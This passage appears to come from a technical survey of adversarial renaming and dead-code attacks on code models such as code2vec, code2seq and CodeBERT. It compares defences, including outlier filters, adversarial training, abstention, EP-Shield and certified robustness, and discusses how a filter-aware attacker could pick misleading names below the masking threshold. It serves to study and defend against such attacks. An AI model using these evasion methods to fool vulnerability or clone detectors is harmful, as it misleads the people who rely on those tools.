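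The undefended model has an F1 score of 100 because the test set contains only methods that it names correctly, so a defended model cannot score higher. If retraining makes code2vec misname five methods that it used to name correctly, and correctly name five others that it used to misname, only the five new errors affect the score. The F1 column therefore probably overstates how much the defences reduce the model's performance, especially those that retrain it.

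Hiding names means replacing every variable name with the same "unknown" token. A renamed method then gives code2vec the same input as the original, so no renaming can succeed. The existing model loses 20 points when names are hidden only at prediction time. A model trained without names loses fewer than 10, because it has learned to rely on the rest of the code. For dead code, the attacker's choice of name no longer matters, but the extra declaration still adds triples to the input. These could in principle change a prediction, so the 100% is not guaranteed.

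Names have to be hidden at prediction time as well as during training. When Srikant and colleagues trained their model on placeholders, its F1 score fell from 33.7 to 30.9, but it remained just as easy to attack at a single site. Hiding names in the test programs too made little difference when the attack could edit five sites, presumably because it could still insert print statements and rename fields.

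Shrinking the vocabulary to remove rare names with unreliable embeddings didn't help against renaming. DAMP still changed 93% of the predictions when the vocabulary had only 10,000 names, and the models with 50,000 and 100,000 names were slightly easier to attack than the original. Yefet and colleagues trained the smaller models themselves but got the original from its developers, so part of the difference may come from the training.

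### Masking the odd name out

Outlier detection needs no retraining. It relies on the idea that an adversarial name has little to do with the other names in the method. For each variable, the filter computes the distance between its embedding and the average embedding of all the other identifiers and literals:

```
distance(z) = | average of e_v over all other symbols v  −  e_z |
```

The filter then takes the variable with the largest distance. If that distance exceeds 2.7, the filter replaces the variable's name with "unknown" before code2vec receives the method. Otherwise it leaves the method unchanged.

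Suppose the other symbols have the embeddings (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). A variable at (2, 2) is 1.4 away from the average, so the filter does not mask it. If an attacker renames it and its new embedding is (4, 3), the distance rises to 3.6 and the filter masks it.

Yefet and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the threshold, aiming for about 75% robustness with a loss of about 2% in F1. A lower threshold masks more names, including harmless ones, which brings the model closer to one without names, while a higher threshold brings it closer to the undefended model. The paper's text reports a final F1 of 97.02 and robustness of 75.35%, but its table lists 97.92 and 74.35%. The table's F1 is more plausible because it lies between the precision and recall listed beside it, as an F1 score must, while 97.02 is below both.

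The filter works much better for some target labels than for others. Averaged over the ten labels, DAMP's success rate with renaming falls from 38.5% to 9.7%, and for `mergeFrom` it falls from 89.6% to 0.02%. But for `load` it falls only from 44.4% to 39.7%, and with dead code it rises from 13.4% to 14.7%. One possible reason is that the names that lead to `mergeFrom` come mostly from generated code and have unusual embeddings, while those that lead to `load` resemble ordinary names.

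### An attacker who knows about the filter

In these experiments, the attacker knows code2vec's weights but not the filter's rule. DAMP therefore picks the name with the best score, however far its embedding lies from the rest of the method. An attacker who knew the rule could choose the best-scoring name that the filter wouldn't mask. The filter also masks at most one variable, so it may not stop an attacker who can edit several.

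The DAMP paper doesn't measure this attack, so the 74.35% applies only to an attacker unaware of the filter. Knowing the rule wouldn't restore the full success rate, because the first-order score tends to rank distant names higher, and many of the best candidates probably lie beyond the threshold. But even random names often mislead code2vec, so many methods probably also have a misleading name within the threshold. Similar limits on names weakened the RNNS attack only a little on average, though those tests used other models.

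Retraining doesn't depend on this kind of secrecy. It builds the defence into the model's weights, and an attacker who has those weights can compute gradients on the defended model.

### Training against the worst edit

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each program as written. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of the program that an attacker could produce:

```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of  [ max over permitted edits q of  J(θ, q(x), y) ]
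```

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the edit q that raises the loss most, and training solves the outer one by adjusting the weights θ. Suppose there are two models and only two permitted edits, with these losses:

| | Original program | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training selects Model 1, which has the lower loss on the original program. Adversarial training selects Model 2, because its worst loss is 0.7, compared with 3.0 for Model 1. This defence depends on how well the attack used in training searches for damaging edits. If the attack never finds edit B, Model 1 appears to have a worst loss of only 0.2, and adversarial training selects it instead.

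Yefet and colleagues used a simpler objective, which adds the loss on the original method to the loss on a version renamed by one step of non-targeted DAMP. This made training about three times slower. The resulting model resisted renaming slightly less well than the filter in the non-targeted test, but slightly better on average in the targeted one, where DAMP succeeded on 7.2% of methods. Targeted attacks that used dead code instead of renaming succeeded on average only about 0.01% of the time.

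Adversarial fine-tuning did much worse. It trains the model normally and then makes one pass through the data using only attacked versions. F1 fell by 15 points, and 86% of the predictions were still vulnerable to renaming. Fine-tuning even lowered robustness to one attack, dead code aimed at `run`, from 77.63% to 56.64%. This result surprised Yefet and colleagues. It may be partly because a single pass shows the model just one attacked version of each method, and the attacker can search again once the weights have changed.

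### Training against more kinds of edit

Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied the min-max objective to all eight of their edits. Training has to compare eight possibilities when each program gets one edit, but 8⁵, or 32,768, when it gets five in sequence, so they trained against one edit at a time. They also prepared the edited programs in advance with a gap for the new token, so training only had to fill the gap using the gradient.

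The table shows F1 scores on full test sets before and after a one-edit gradient attack. It covers a sequence-to-sequence model (seq2seq) and code2seq, which, like code2vec, reads paths through the syntax tree.

| Model and data | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java-small | 37.8 | 23.3 | 40.7 | 32.0 |
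| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 | 17.2 | 37.8 | 32.8 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 | 16.2 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| seq2seq, Py150 | 34.3 | 22.0 | 41.8 | 37.1 |
| code2seq, Java-small | 41.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 | 31.6 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 | 19.6 | 40.6 | 27.5 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 23.8 |
| code2seq, Py150 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 40.2 | 29.5 |

Adversarial training raised the score without an attack in seven of the eight cases, so its only drawback in those cases was the extra computation. The gradient isn't responsible for this gain, since filling the gaps with random tokens raised the unattacked score of seq2seq by almost as much or slightly more. The models probably improved because they saw more varied code, as each training set contained only 150,000 programs.

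Random tokens also provided between half and five sixths of the protection that gradient-chosen tokens did. On CodeSearchNet Java, for example, random tokens raised seq2seq's score under attack from 17.2 to 30.1, and gradient-chosen tokens raised it to 32.8. The random-token version still used the most harmful of the eight edits for each program. That selection seems to matter, because adding one randomly edited copy of each program to the training data gave code2seq almost no protection.

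Training against single edits also helped against attacks that could make five. An attack allowed five edits lowered the ordinary seq2seq model's score on CodeSearchNet Java from 32.3 to 9.8, but lowered the adversarially trained model's score only from 37.8 to 29.7. code2seq gained less from the training throughout. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because one edit can change several of the paths that code2seq takes as input.

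### How much the training attack matters

Srikant and colleagues tested whether training against a stronger attack makes a model more robust. They trained one Python model against Ramakrishnan's attack and another against their own smoothed alternating attack, then attacked both at one site. The table shows success rates per word.

| Trained against | Ramakrishnan's attack | Alternating attack | Alternating with smoothing |
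|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Ramakrishnan's attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Alternating with smoothing | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training against the stronger attack gave better protection against all three attacks, as expected from the min-max argument. Oddly, training against Ramakrishnan's attack hardly reduced that attack's success rate, but it removed most of the advantage gained from smoothing and from choosing where to edit. Srikant and colleagues don't report how well the two defended models perform without an attack, so any loss in performance from the extra protection is unknown.

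A model can stay vulnerable to attacks unlike the one it trained on. STRATA, for example, misled a model that resisted gradient-guided edits. Retraining on an attack's output doesn't always stop that attack either. After Zhang and colleagues retrained their classifiers on examples generated by MHM, the attack still succeeded on about half of the programs.

Gao and colleagues developed a version of adversarial training alongside their attack, which borrows features from other programs. They report that this training improved the robustness of every model they tested more than other defences did, against both earlier attacks and their own.

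### Using less of the program and declining to answer

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) argue that adversarial training alone achieves little because most models process the whole program, so an edit anywhere can affect every prediction. Their models predict the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. They count a prediction as robust only if it survives a search of up to 1,300 sets of edits. Adversarial training alone raised the share of robust predictions by 0.2 to 7 percentage points across five models.

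They therefore combined it with two other techniques. One lets the model abstain by giving it an extra label for "no answer". The model makes a prediction only if the probability of that label is low enough. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, for example, that probability must be at most 0.1.

The other technique removes parts of the program that a prediction doesn't need. The expression `parseInt(hex, radix)` returns a number whatever its arguments are called, so a model that predicts its type can ignore both names. To find the relevant parts, Bielik and Vechev use the input gradient, which attackers also use. They sum the gradient's absolute values at each position in the program and treat a large total as a sign of relevance. An optimiser then keeps as few edges of the program's graph as possible while leaving a path from every relevant element to the prediction. Whether an edge stays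 depends on its type and the kinds of element it connects, not on names, so an attacker can't bring back a discarded part by renaming something.

Training produces several models in sequence. Each model predicts types only where it is confident and writes them into the program, and the next model works on the remaining cases. With a strict accuracy target, a sequence of seven models made predictions for about 29% of the cases, with 99.93% accuracy and 99.98% robustness.

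Those figures count abstaining as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%. Of the cases that the sequence answered correctly before the attack, an attacker could make it abstain on 10%. The other 90% stayed correct under every edit in the search, and they made up about 26% of all cases. For about another 71% of cases, the developer gets no prediction.

The fairer comparison forces the system to answer every time. For the graph network GGNN, robustness rose from 52.1% with ordinary training to 67.0%, compared with 57.9% for adversarial training alone, and accuracy rose slightly, from 86.7% to 87.7%. For a graph version of the transformer, robustness rose from 47.4% to 62.3%, but accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.6%. Bielik and Vechev name training time as a disadvantage, since training ten models in sequence takes ten times as long as training one. They also leave open how well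 the approach would work on other tasks. Predicting a method's name, for example, may need evidence from the whole method body, which would leave less to remove.

### Rewriting suspicious names

In 2025, Mu and colleagues developed another filter, EP-Shield, which checks whether names suit the code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model for code, on GPT-4's ratings and corrected versions of attacked programs. EP-Shield can score how natural a program's names are or replace unnatural ones before the victim model processes the code.

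The table shows how often each defence restored the correct output, averaged over four renaming attacks (ALERT, MHM, BeamAttack and WIR).

| Task | Victim | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| | CodeGPT | 20.8% | 98.2% |
| | PLBART | 89.8% | 98.6% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 92.2% | 95.9% |
| | CodeGPT | 88.5% | 93.4% |
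| | PLBART | 87.5% | 87.2% |
| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| | CodeGPT | 65.9% | 89.0% |
| | PLBART | 80.2% | 89.7% |

The improvement of "up to 83.36%" reported in the abstract comes from CodeGPT on clone detection, where fine-tuning failed almost completely. In the other eight rows, EP-Shield ranges from 0.3 points worse to 23 points better.

Fine-tuning looks far more effective here than it did on code2vec, but the tests differ. Mu and colleagues collected programs that had already misled the unprotected models and checked how many of those predictions the defence corrected. A robustness test should let the attacker search again with the defence in place, and theirs didn't. They suggest using their naturalness score as a constraint on future attacks, and an informed attacker would do the same. None of the four attacks uses gradients.

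EP-Shield repaired between 87% and 99.5% of examples from RNNS, an attack missing from its training data, but only 69% to 77% on author identification. Giving variables more conventional names may remove some of the author's own habits, which the victim model needs to identify the author.

Using the score as an alarm with a threshold of 2 out of 5 also flags some unaltered programs. If one program in a thousand is adversarial, an alarm that wrongly flags 6% of unaltered programs raises about 60 false alarms for each real attack, even if it catches every attack. This alarm would miss some, because GPT-4 gave a score of 3 or more to almost half of BeamAttack's examples against PLBART's summaries. Raising the threshold to 3 would catch more of these, but it would flag 7% to 17% of unaltered code. The defence also requires running a model with 7 billion parameters in front of a much smaller one.

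### Guarantees for every permitted edit

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness, whereas a certificate proves that no permitted edit can change the prediction. Hiding names from the model gives this kind of guarantee, but only against edits that change the hidden names, not against reordering or adding statements.

Bielik and Vechev point out that removing irrelevant parts of the program makes robustness easier to prove. If a prediction depends on one variable with 10,000 possible names, running the model once for each name shows whether any of them changes the prediction. Two such variables require about 100 million runs. They describe such proofs as an extension of their method, so their published robustness figures come from searches rather than proofs.

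Interval bound propagation covers all permitted names without listing them, by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, suppose the correct label's lead over its rival is 2a − b, where a stays between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1 for all permitted names. The lead is then at least 2·1 − 1 = 1, so no permitted name can change the prediction. However, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the lower limit on the lead may fall below zero even when no permitted name can change the prediction. In that case, the method can't prove that the prediction is safe.

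In 2019, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues and Robin Jia and colleagues both used interval bounds to verify that replacing words or characters couldn't change a text model's prediction. These guarantees for discrete inputs already existed when Yefet and colleagues wrote that they knew of none. Yefet and colleagues added that even the guarantees for continuous inputs covered only networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters, while code2vec has about 350 million. Bielik and Vechev suggested adapting the techniques used for text to code, but considered it an open problem to make them precise and fast enough for realistic networks.
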